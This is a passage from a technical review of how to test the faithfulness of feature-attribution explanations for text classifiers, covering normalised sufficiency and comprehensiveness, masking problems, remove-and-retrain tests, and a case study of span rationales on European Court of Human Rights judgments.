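The null difference fixes the two ends of the scale, but classifiers also differ in how their confidence falls between them. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both models output 1 when all the inputs are present and 0 when none is, so both have a null difference of 1. Removing the inputs in their true order of importance lowers the output by an average of 0.75 in the first model and 0.90 in the second. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer inputs, and dividing by the null difference does not remove this gap.

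Edin and colleagues instead search for the best and worst possible removal orders for each input, and rescale:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

Both perfect explanations then score 1 on comprehensiveness. In tests with twelve language models and eight attribution methods, normalising often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it changed the order of attribution methods within a model much less. The rank correlation between raw and normalised results was 0.81 to 0.99 for methods and 0.25 to 1.00 for models. Edin and colleagues conclude that normalising is essential for comparing models but may be unnecessary for comparing methods on one model and one dataset, though they did not test enough cases to rule out exceptions.

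This suggests that normalising alone is unlikely to explain why MaRC and ISR did well on one court classifier, although Carton and colleagues' normalisation weights documents differently. Edin and colleagues' version would be hard to run on court judgments. It took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens, and the number of classifier runs grows with the square of the text's length. The judgments in Namazov and colleagues' experiments average about 4,300 tokens, so each would take roughly 12 hours even if individual runs were no slower on longer texts.

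### The out-of-distribution objection

Every probability in these formulas except p(x) comes from a text with words removed. Such texts are out of distribution, or unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider Hooker and colleagues' argument about unfamiliar inputs incomplete. They reply that, for one fixed classifier, removing the words did cause the fall in confidence.

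Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on the random starting weights and the training settings. They imagine a classifier trained to rate single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in training, so the data did not teach the classifier what to predict for it.

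That lone mask token is also the empty input used to compute p(∅), so the objection applies directly to the normalised scores. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, gave fully masked texts to classifiers they had trained in the ordinary way. The classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class. For such a classifier, p(∅) is a poor measure of what it would predict without evidence.

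How words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from film-review sentences in several ways and found that replacing embeddings with zeros could lower accuracy by 10 points more than using a mask token. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives an example with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and the rationale "gorgeous" and "seductive". The classifier's confidence is 0.78 on the phrase and 0.50 on an empty input. Deleting the other words lowers the confidence to 0.72, which gives a normalised sufficiency of 0.79. Replacing them with words from other examples lowers it to 0.61, which gives a normalised sufficiency of 0.39.

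Basu and Chakraborty also compared attention-based rationales with random ones of the same size, using seven language models and four datasets. In 5 of 28 cases, switching between deletion and replacement changed whether the attention-based rationales counted as better than random.

### Soft masking

Zhao and Aletras address the objection by damaging the text less abruptly. They erase part of each token's embedding, depending on its attribution score. To measure sufficiency, they keep each number in the embedding with a probability equal to the score, so a token with a score of 0.4 keeps about 40 per cent of its numbers. To measure comprehensiveness, they erase each number with that probability, so the same token loses about 40 per cent. They then put the resulting confidences into the normalised formulas, without having to choose a rationale length.

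The new scores were tested on four datasets with five attribution methods by counting how often each score rated a real explanation above a random one. They raised this share from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. However, comprehensiveness got slightly worse on a reading-comprehension dataset, and sufficiency got worse on news articles.

These results are modest, since chance level is 0.5. The test counts ties against a score, which may explain some of the low figures. It also assumes that real attribution methods are usually more faithful than random scores, which is part of what a faithfulness score is meant to establish.

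Soft masking also reintroduces the length problem in another form. If every token has an attribution score of 1, the sufficiency test keeps every token and the comprehensiveness test erases every token, so both scores are perfect. A fair comparison therefore needs attribution scores on a common scale. For a plain set of spans, soft masking is the same as ordinary masking, because each token has a score of 1 if it is in the rationale and 0 if it is not.

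### Training the classifier on masked text

The other reply is to train the model on masked text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) considers a masking test valid only if the model saw masked contexts during training.

Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training document, with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with tokens removed.

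It also changed the explanation scores. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, LIME's lead over integrated gradients in raw sufficiency shrank from 24 points to 6. Hase and colleagues also tried a simple search that generates random rationales and keeps the best-scoring one. Its comprehensiveness fell on every dataset they reported, by up to 24 points. They conclude that high scores are easier to find when the inputs are unfamiliar, because it is easier to find a set of words that pushes the confidence to 0 or 1. That is a reason for caution about MaRC and ISR, which both search for such sets.

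Madsen and colleagues extended the idea to every level of masking. During training, they left half of each batch intact and masked each text in the other half at a random rate between 0 and 100 per cent. This range matters for normalised scores because it includes completely masked texts, whereas Hase and colleagues' training copies always kept at least 5 per cent of their tokens. Across 16 datasets, the classifiers did as well on ordinary text as before, though they needed up to about twice as much training. On fully masked text, they now did about as well as guessing the most common class. In a statistical test of the classifiers' internal activations, masked texts no longer appeared unusual, except for fully masked texts in a few datasets.

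With these classifiers, Madsen and colleagues masked the most important tokens in steps, recalculating the importance scores each time, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from masking random tokens. On their scale, 0 means no better than random, and 100 means performance drops at once to its fully masked level. On short film reviews, integrated gradients scored 106 when it distinguished evidence for the class from evidence against it, and 45 when it did not. Masking one token at a time to measure its importance scored 171, and a search that directly optimised the test scored 187. Scores above 100 are possible because removing only the supporting evidence can push the classifier to the opposite class. The two highest-scoring methods use masking themselves, so they benefit most from a classifier that can handle masked input.

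Both training schemes mask tokens at random rather than in spans, so at low masking rates they rarely mask 15 neighbouring tokens. Removing a 15-token span may therefore still produce an input less like those the classifier was trained on than removing 15 scattered tokens would.

Both schemes also produce a new classifier, so they suit someone who is about to train one and wants to be able to test its explanations. For a classifier already in use, Basu and Chakraborty argue for testing the unchanged model, because adapting it to damaged text creates a different model, and the test then measures how faithful the explanations are for that model instead of the one making the decisions.

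## What does removing words and retraining measure?

A retraining test measures how well a new model can predict the labels once the highlighted words are gone. The steps of ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues designed for images, are nearly the same for text:

1. Train a classifier and use one explanation method to score every input in the training set and the test set.
2. Mask the same share of each input, such as the top-scoring 10 per cent. Hooker and colleagues replaced pixels with the average colour, while a text version replaces tokens with a mask token.
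3. Train a new classifier on the masked training set and measure its accuracy on the masked test set.
4. Repeat the training several times, because accuracy varies from run to run. Hooker and colleagues trained five classifiers each time.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for larger shares, up to 90 per cent, and plot accuracy against the share masked.
6. Draw a second curve for inputs masked at random.

A good explanation method has an accuracy curve well below the one for random masking, because masking its top-scoring features removes more of the information a newly trained classifier could use.

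Hooker and colleagues base their case for retraining on an experiment with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their classifier was 76.68 per cent accurate on intact photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but new classifiers trained on such photographs reached 63.53 per cent. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the original classifier could not use it in that form.

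They then tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three image datasets. Plain gradients and integrated gradients generally did no better than random masking, and often did worse. With the top 90 per cent of pixels masked according to integrated gradients, new ImageNet classifiers were 68.20 per cent accurate, compared with 63.53 per cent for random masking. Averaging the scores over 15 noisy copies of each image did not help. Squaring the scores before averaging them (SmoothGrad-Squared) or taking their variance (VarGrad) did far better than random masking. Applied to gradients, these two methods reduced accuracy to about 11 and 10 per cent respectively.

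Each point on a ROAR curve needs its own training runs, so researchers have mostly used the test at small scale. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still rates ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. Most recent work on retraining tests is about images.

### Label information is not the model's reasoning

A new model trained on the masked data can usually reach higher accuracy when more information about the label remains in that data. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this information as mutual information, which measures how much knowing the masked input reduces uncertainty about the label.

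The words whose removal hurts a retrained model can be quite different from the words the original model relied on. Suppose again that a classifier labels almost any review containing "but" as negative. A faithful explanation would highlight "but". If "but" were masked throughout the dataset, a new classifier could learn from phrases such as "not good" and do just as well, so the faithful explanation would get a poor ROAR result. An explanation that highlighted "not good" would get a better one, although the original classifier ignored those words. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, raise the same objection, that a retrained model may use parts of the input that the original ignored.

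Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data can also be read this way. Each example has 16 features, and only four carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. A linear model that was not retrained lost accuracy quickly, while retrained models lost none until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining gave a worthless ranking a good score.

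The formula for the data suggests a different conclusion:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

Here x is the list of 16 features, and the label depends on whether z is positive. The list a is zero for the 12 uninformative features, η is noise that affects all 16, and ε is a little extra noise. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate η and subtract it from the other four. The fixed-model test is therefore correct that the model relies on them, and removing them harms its predictions. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone, so ROAR is also correct that the data can be classified without the other 12.

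Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the original model very likely used the removed features. If accuracy does not fall, the features may have been useless to the model, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the input.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that even a fall in retrained accuracy can mislead. In their counterexample, the label always equals the first of two features. The explanation names the first feature for one model and the second for another. Removing the second feature leaves the label easy to predict. If a rule changes every explanation to name the first feature, retrained accuracy falls to chance for both models. The ROAR result improves even though the explanation no longer depends on the model.

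### Redundancy and Recursive ROAR

When a text contains redundant clues to its label, a retraining test can fail to show that an explanation is faithful. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the classifier relies on "great", a faithful method ranks "great" first and may rank "liked" low. Masking "great" hardly affects a new classifier, because it can still predict the label from "liked". An ordinary ROAR curve that stays near the random one is therefore inconclusive.

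Their fix, Recursive ROAR, recalculates the scores after each round. It masks the top 10 per cent of tokens, trains a new model, scores the remaining tokens with that model, and masks another 10 per cent. Once "great" is masked, the new model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method should now rank it highly. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, with a linear model's weights as the explanation, Recursive ROAR produced the same curve as removing the features in their true order of importance, but ordinary ROAR did not.

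Madsen and colleagues tested four token-level methods on eight datasets, using two kinds of model: an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT. For RoBERTa, they repeated only the final training on labelled data. They trained five models at each step and summarised each curve in one number:

score = 100 × (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and performance on fully masked text)

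A score of 0 means the method did no better than random masking, and a negative score means it did worse. The table gives the scores rounded to whole numbers. RoBERTa has no attention score because there is no agreed way to combine its many sets of attention weights.

| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: input-times-gradient | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: input-times-gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
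|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 16 | 8 | 28 | 38 | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Film reviews | 30 | 3 | 28 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 35 |
| Sentence pairs | 37 | 19 | −11 | −14 | 51 | 41 | 57 |
| Diabetes records | 67 | 57 | 34 | 11 | 58 | 53 | 26 |
| Anaemia records | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Synthetic questions, one fact | 67 | 66 | 71 | 59 | 64 | 52 | 48 |
| Synthetic questions, two facts | 75 | 66 | 67 | 35 | 58 | 48 | 42 |
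| Synthetic questions, three facts | 78 | 73 | 54 | 26 | 34 | 22 | −28 |

No method did best across all datasets and models. On RoBERTa, integrated gradients did best on the two film datasets and the sentence pairs, while the plain gradient did best on the other five. Some of these leads are uncertain. For example, the gradient's 95 per cent interval on the diabetes records runs from 38 to 72. The model mattered as much as the data. On sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored −14 with the LSTM and 57 with RoBERTa. A ranking from one classifier on one dataset, such as Namazov and colleagues' ranking for court judgments, may therefore not hold for other classifiers or datasets.

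The diabetes records show how much redundancy can matter. They are hospital notes that average about 2,200 tokens and repeat much of their information. On these records, the plain gradient looked faithful for both kinds of model only when tested with Recursive ROAR.

Masking tokens in steps of 10 per cent can still leave redundant information in the text, because all the tokens in a step are chosen before a new model is trained and tested. Madsen and colleagues also tried masking one token at a time. On the three-fact questions, masking ten tokens this way, according to RoBERTa's gradients, lowered accuracy to about 30 per cent, whereas masking about 30 tokens in one batch lowered it only to about 65 per cent.

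Rescoring also makes the test less informative about the model that someone wants explained, since most of the scores now come from explaining replacement models. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates a method on a type of model, not on one particular trained model. Rescoring also multiplies the running time of slow methods. At MaRC's speed, nine rounds on 10,000 short texts would take four to six months on one processor, not counting repeat runs.

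### Masks that give away the label

Masking can also add information about the label. Madsen and colleagues illustrate this with the word "and", which is slightly more common in positive reviews. Suppose it appears in 600 of 1,000 positive reviews and 400 of 1,000 negative ones. A classifier that uses only this word can be right 60 per cent of the time. If an explanation method marks "and" as important only in the positive reviews, masking removes it from those reviews and leaves it in the 400 negative ones. A new classifier can then label every review containing "and" as negative and the rest as positive, and be right 70 per cent of the time.

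This happens because the explanations depend on the label. Madsen and colleagues explain the correct label for each document, so that the classifier's mistakes do not affect the test. Explaining the predicted label instead would reveal the prediction, which is nearly as informative as the correct label when the classifier is accurate. They argue that this leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

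Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify a similar problem as a main reason respected methods do badly in ROAR. A feature that counts against the predicted class gets a negative score, so it stays in place when the highest-scoring features are masked. "Gorgeous" would stay in negative reviews but be masked in positive ones, so it would become a reliable sign of a negative review. Hooker and colleagues' results fit this account. When they squared the scores, so that strong evidence on either side ranked highly, the basic methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random.

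Cai and colleagues suggest ranking features by the absolute value of their scores. This would not work for MaRC, because its mask values run from 0 to 1 and both irrelevant words and evidence against the class get low values. Plain attention weights are never negative, and a token can have a high weight whichever class it supports. Attention may therefore have an advantage in this test that is unrelated to faithfulness.

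The positions of the masks can reveal the label even without the remaining features. Rong and colleagues imagine a task in which a classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, and masking it leaves a blank patch on the same side. A new classifier trained on the masked images can infer the side from the patch, so accuracy does not fall and the good explanation gets a poor score.

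To find out how serious this is, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks alone, with no pixel values, for a dataset of small images in ten classes. Its accuracy reached almost 80 per cent for one explanation method, compared with 85 per cent for a classifier trained on the full images. They separate the two sources of information as follows:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

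I stands for mutual information, x′ for the masked input, C for the label and M for the mask. The left side determines the ROAR result. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining features, which is what ROAR should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add to the masked input. If the mask is plainly visible in that input, the third term is zero and the information in the mask counts in full.

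A mask token is always visible, so the third term is zero for text as well. The generator that encodes the label in the position of the word it selects is an extreme case, because a new classifier could predict every label from the mask. With ordinary explanations, the size of the effect depends on whether evidence for different classes tends to appear in different places.

Rong and colleagues' solution, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the masks hard to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving direct neighbours twice the weight of diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. They ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation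 rose to 0.61.

The new filling also made the rankings from tests with and without retraining agree more closely. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.15 to 0.84. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time for evaluating one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Papers on image classifiers still use ROAD, for instance *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

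In these experiments, much of the disagreement between fixed-model and retraining tests came from how the researchers filled the gaps. The same could be true of text. However, ROAD has no direct equivalent for text, because no word is the average of its neighbours. A language model could fill the gaps with plausible words, but it might restore the evidence that was removed, for example by completing "the film is ___ ___ and drags" with "not great". Cai and colleagues object to generated fillings in general because the tester loses precise control over what has changed.

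### Keeping only the rationale

The reverse test keeps the top-scoring features, masks everything else and trains a new model on what is left. High accuracy is now the good result. Hooker and colleagues called this KAR (Keep And Retrain) and found that it separated methods less clearly than ROAR. Some of their ImageNet results nevertheless differ sharply between the two tests:

| Method | Accuracy with only the top 10% kept (higher is better) | Accuracy with the top 90% removed (lower is better) |
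|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 63.25 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 53.38 | 10.41 |

Removing the top 90 per cent leaves the bottom 10 per cent, so the two columns compare equal amounts of image. For integrated gradients, both the top tenth and the bottom tenth were more informative than a random tenth. Cai and colleagues' account predicts this, since the bottom of the ranking holds the strongest evidence against the class. VarGrad's bottom tenth was nearly useless, but its top tenth was less useful than random pixels, so a method can be the best at finding what to remove and the worst at finding what to keep. VarGrad tends to mark whole objects, and Song and colleagues found that merely blurring the scores usually improves a ROAR result.

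Carton and colleagues ran a keep-only test with human highlights on six text datasets. They compared RoBERTa's accuracy when it was trained and tested on full texts, trained on full texts but tested on highlights, and trained and tested on highlights. The model trained on highlights was more accurate on them than the model trained on full texts in four of the six datasets, though the gain was significant only for the sentence-pair dataset E-SNLI. In three of those four, it also beat the model trained and tested on full texts.

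A model can thus learn a task better from human highlights than from the whole document, so the highlights are informative about the label. That does not make them faithful explanations of any classifier, because the annotators were explaining their own judgements. The highlights may also leak the label through their length. In E-SNLI, annotators highlighted close to 40 per cent of the words when one sentence followed from the other, but 16 per cent when the sentences were unrelated in meaning. Carton and colleagues deleted the words that were not highlighted, so a retrained model could have guessed the class partly from the length of the remaining text.

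Cai and colleagues prefer keep-only tests to removal tests because a method can do well on a keep-only test without finding every copy of the evidence. On three small image datasets, integrated gradients came first in every keep-only test but anywhere from first to last under ROAR. They count this in favour of the keep-only test, since theory led them to expect integrated gradients to win. In doing so, they assume part of what a faithfulness test should be used to find out, and Madsen and colleagues' results on text give little reason to expect one method to win everywhere.

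Their more useful change is to freeze the network's hidden layers and retrain only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class probabilities. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also leaves most of the explained model intact, so the new model is less able to learn from evidence that the original did not use. In this version of the test, integrated gradients did no better than random on a transformer that classified images. BERT and RoBERTa are also transformers, but they process text.

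## Where did the two kinds of test disagree about spans?

The two kinds of test disagreed about spans in a study of human rights judgments that Namazov and colleagues posted on 18 January 2026. MaRC had the best normalised scores but not the best result after retraining. Part of the disagreement appeared before retraining, when the researchers looked at the classifier's decisions instead of its confidence.

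### The judgments and the classifier

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It rejects about 90 per cent of applications as inadmissible, without deciding whether there was a violation. Earlier datasets contained too few admissible cases, so Namazov and colleagues built a new one using filters defined with a legal expert. A case counts as positive if the court found a violation of any article. One filter searches for the word "award" (redress for a victim), and others remove cases with an ambiguous outcome. About a third of the cases concern Article 6, the right to a fair trial, and a fifth concern Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life.

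The classifier is LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text and then trained further to predict "violation" or "no violation". Its F1 score was 0.77 overall, 0.76 on Article 6 cases and 0.83 on Article 8 cases. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1. Half of the wrong predictions were in Article 6 cases, perhaps because their procedural questions are harder to recognise in the text.

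LEGAL-BERT can read only 512 tokens, and the judgments average about 4,300. Brinner and Zarrieß trained on one randomly chosen chunk of each long text. A random chunk can easily leave out what matters in a legal case, so Namazov and colleagues added a layer that combines information from all the chunks before the classifier makes its prediction.

### Changes to MaRC and ISR

The researchers left MaRC almost unchanged, but made it explain the class the classifier predicted instead of the correct one. They kept the original settings for sparsity and smoothness, which came from film reviews, and nobody knows whether those settings suit court judgments.

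ISR changed much more. The original returns one rationale per text, either scattered or contiguous, and Chrysostomou and Aletras tested it on datasets whose texts averaged between 18 and 363 words. Namazov and colleagues thought that one rationale could not justify the outcome of a whole case, and that scattered tokens were unsuitable for legal decisions. Their version returns several spans, each at least five tokens long:

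1. Score every token with each of seven methods: the six in the original, plus random scores.
2. For each permitted length, slide a window through the judgment one token at a time and add up the scores inside it.
3. Combine overlapping windows by averaging their scores, and keep those that score above the average for their length.
4. Compare the resulting sets of spans, and choose the one whose removal changes the classifier's output most.

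The random scores are a questionable addition. Chrysostomou and Aletras used them only as a baseline, but ISR can return spans that no real attribution method favoured if masking them happens to move the output further than masking the alternatives. ISR also uses different scoring methods for different judgments, and their scores have very different ranges. This ruled out soft masking, which needs scores on a common scale.

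On average, MaRC highlighted 29 spans of about 18 tokens in each judgment, and ISR highlighted 45 spans of about 13 tokens. That works out to about 520 tokens per judgment for MaRC and 570 for ISR, each roughly an eighth of an average judgment.

### Scores from the unchanged classifier

Namazov and colleagues reported two normalised scores and two F1 scores for each method. F1-Suff is the classifier's F1 when it is given only the rationale. F1-Comp is its F1 when the rationale is missing, so a lower value is better.

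| Method | NormSuff (higher is better) | NormComp (higher is better) | F1-Suff (higher is better) | F1-Comp (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| DeepLift | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Scaled attention | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
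| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The number of spans implies that the researchers explained about 334 judgments, which puts the standard error of an average score between 0 and 1 at about 0.03 at most. MaRC's lead on the normalised scores is therefore far too large to be due to chance. The difference between LIME and random tokens on NormComp (0.46 against 0.45) is too small to distinguish from chance.

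ISR did well on only one of the two normalised scores. Its NormComp of 0.62 was second to MaRC's, but its NormSuff of 0.28 was hardly above the 0.25 for random tokens. LIME and scaled attention both reached 0.31, so ISR would have scored higher on sufficiency by using either one for every judgment. Namazov and colleagues consider this normal for a method that combines several others, and ISR's search also doesn't reward sufficiency. Still, the method did better in the original experiments by Chrysostomou and Aletras, where choosing the best scoring method for each text gave significantly more sufficient rationales than a fixed scoring method in 18 of 24 comparisons.

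NormComp equals 1 minus the NormSuff of the unhighlighted text, so it also measures how much that text supports the prediction. The text outside MaRC's spans preserved about 0.22 of the classifier's confidence above the empty-input level, compared with 0.61 for the spans. For ISR, the text outside the spans preserved 0.38 and the spans only 0.28. MaRC is the only method in the table whose highlights supported the prediction better than the rest of the judgment did, even though they covered only an eighth of the text.

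All the NormComp scores call for caution, because masking random tokens already removed 0.45 of the classifier's confidence above the empty-input level. Some of that loss may come from real evidence among the masked tokens, and some from the classifier's poor handling of text with gaps. MaRC's score of 0.78 is 0.33 above this random baseline, and ISR's 0.62 is 0.17 above it. Integrated gradients and attention both scored slightly below it.

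### Confidence and decisions

The F1 scores come from the same unchanged classifier, but they rank the methods differently. On F1-Comp, LIME did best with 0.41, although its NormComp was no better than random. MaRC and attention followed with 0.44 each. ISR scored 0.52, close to the random 0.54, although it had come second on NormComp. Attention did best on F1-Suff with 0.73, although its NormSuff was only 0.26. MaRC, which was far ahead on NormSuff, came fourth on F1-Suff with 0.58. Input-times-gradient, which is not in the table, scored 0.57 on F1-Suff and 0.48 on F1-Comp.

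These rankings can differ because NormComp measures how far confidence falls, while F1 changes only when the classifier switches to the other class. Suppose the classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.40 on an empty input. If masking a rationale lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.55, NormComp is 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73, but the decision stays the same. If masking lowers the confidence from 0.60 to 0.48, NormComp is only 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60, but the decision changes. A method can therefore remove most of the classifier's confidence across a dataset without changing many decisions, which seems to be roughly what ISR did.

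Chrysostomou and Aletras use one version of this F1 score, which treats the classifier's predictions on the full texts as the correct answers and so measures how consistently the classifier keeps its decisions. They found that their method lowered F1 more than fixed scoring methods did, which makes its near-random F1-Comp on the court judgments more surprising. The change to contiguous spans, the longer texts, the random scores and the different classifier could each have contributed to that result.

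Namazov and colleagues conclude that F1 scores are not enough for judging rationales, because F1 ignores the classifier's confidence. It is just as reasonable to object that confidence-based measures can give credit to text that doesn't affect which label the classifier predicts. A lawyer who wants to know why the classifier predicted a violation may care more about which text would have changed the prediction than about which text moved its confidence from 0.95 to 0.55.

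The range of F1 scores that can separate the methods is also narrower than it appears in the table. The classifier's F1 was 0.77 on intact judgments and 0.54 after random tokens were masked. If F1-Comp is measured against the court's decisions, random masking lowered F1 by 0.23, and masking the tokens LIME chose lowered it by only another 0.13. If it is measured against the classifier's own predictions, F1 starts at 1, so random masking lowered it even more. LIME's lead of 0.03 over MaRC and attention is too small to rank the three.

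### After retraining

Attention did best when Namazov and colleagues ran ROAR. With integrated gradients, performance fell sharply at first but then spiked as more tokens were removed. ISR did better than MaRC, but both did worse than attention.

The retraining result contradicts the normalised scores. Attention ranked first after retraining, although it was at or below the random level on both normalised scores. MaRC was far ahead on both scores but ranked behind ISR after retraining.

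Retraining can't fully explain attention's rise, because attention also had the best F1-Suff and shared second place on F1-Comp, both without retraining. Part of the change in rank comes from counting decisions instead of measuring confidence. By contrast, only ROAR ranked ISR above MaRC. Both tests that removed rationales from the unchanged classifier's input put MaRC ahead, by 0.78 to 0.62 on NormComp and by 0.44 to 0.52 on F1-Comp, where lower is better.

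Even this reversal doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the two tests also mask different tokens. F1-Comp masks the spans that a reader would see, while ROAR masks a set share of tokens from a ranking of all tokens, which can include only part of a span or many tokens outside the spans. Measuring the effect of retraining alone would require running the original and retrained classifiers on the same masked judgments and comparing their F1 scores.

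Namazov and colleagues hypothesise, but did not test, that MaRC and ISR depend more on whole spans than on single tokens. If so, a test based on token ranks would put both methods at a disadvantage. The hypothesis fits the order of the two methods reasonably well, since ISR builds its spans from token scores and MaRC smooths its mask across neighbouring words. It fits the fixed-model results less well, because ISR's whole spans were hardly better than random tokens on NormSuff and F1-Comp. They should have done better if ISR captured whole spans well.

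The removal rule may also have affected the ranking. The researchers removed tokens according to their positive scores, so evidence against the predicted class stayed in place and could reveal the label, as Cai and colleagues found with images. This could explain why performance recovered under integrated gradients. The rule may also have hurt MaRC, but not attention, whose weights are never negative.

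The spike could also be ordinary variation between training runs. Namazov and colleagues present the ROAR results only as a graph, so the size of attention's lead is hard to judge. The study covers one English dataset and one classifier, and Madsen and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking could change with a different dataset or classifier.

### The legal expert's verdict

Namazov and colleagues also asked whether the highlights made sense to a lawyer. One legal expert marked rationales in ten cases under Articles 6 and 8. A second expert, who did not know the cases and saw only the highlighted text, then judged 30 sets of rationales, one each from MaRC, ISR and the first expert for every case. For each set, the second expert judged whether the rationales, taken together, supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred.

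Nine of the ten ISR sets failed on both questions, as did seven of the ten MaRC sets. In a Russian case about a flat and an eviction, ISR's highlights included fragments such as "on appeal . 15 . on 13", which joins the end of one numbered paragraph to the start of the next. The expert commented, "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all." Other highlights broke off just before or after the fact that mattered.

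Some disagreements between the methods and the experts were easier to understand. In *Vassallo v. Hungary*, a case about children whose mother had kept them in Hungary after a holiday, both methods highlighted the opening statement that the case concerned a failure to examine the matter swiftly. The first expert instead chose the facts behind the complaint: the family's life in Spain, the mother's departure with the children and the court orders to return them. A classifier could use the opening statement to recognise a type of case that often ends in a violation, but the statement only reports what the applicant alleged.

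The human rationales were fewer and longer. The first expert marked 91 passages, usually whole paragraphs or large parts of them, compared with 108 spans from ISR and 168 from MaRC. The human passages contained 3,959 tokens and MaRC's spans 5,183, so MaRC's poor result was not due to a shortage of text. Its spans in these cases averaged about 31 tokens, compared with 18 across the dataset, which should have made them easier to understand than usual.

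In an earlier round, the researchers asked for a judgement on each span separately. Across five cases, only 13 of 159 MaRC spans and 8 of 170 ISR spans supported the outcome. They later dropped this measure because a single span gives so little information about a case. They also tried using language models as judges, but the models' agreement with the second expert was fair at best, with wide confidence intervals. The result therefore rests on one person's view of ten cases. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.y.s.s and colleagues, 2023) describes how complicated it is to identify the facts relevant to a case's outcome, so another expert might have judged some spans differently, though probably not the fragments that no reader can understand.

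Namazov and colleagues take the results as evidence that the classifier's reasons for predicting a violation differ from a lawyer's. Other studies of legal classifiers show that this mismatch is not limited to methods that produce spans. Xu and colleagues found limited agreement between models and experts. *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, by Staliunaite, Valvoda and Satoh, found only very weak correlations between integrated-gradients scores and the rationales in the same court's rulings.

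But a highlight can seem senseless either because the classifier may rely on text that a lawyer would ignore, such as dates and procedural phrases, or because the explanation method may have picked the wrong text. An expert who sees only the highlights cannot tell which. MaRC's NormSuff gives some support to the first cause, because the classifier kept 0.61 of its confidence above the empty-input level when it saw only MaRC's highlights. For ISR the second cause is at least as likely, since its highlights supported the classifier's predictions hardly better than random tokens did.

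## How much of the span methods' lead comes from length or from optimising the score?

Length can't explain why MaRC beat ISR on the court judgments, but it may explain part of MaRC's lead over the token-level methods. Both normalised scores tend to rise as a rationale gets longer. Namazov and colleagues did not hold length equal across methods, and they acknowledge that this can affect the scores. MaRC and ISR also had an advantage unrelated to length, because both search for text with a large effect on the classifier's output, and the scores measure that effect.

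### Length on the court judgments

ISR highlighted about 570 tokens per judgment, roughly 10 per cent more than MaRC's 519, but still did worse on both normalised scores.

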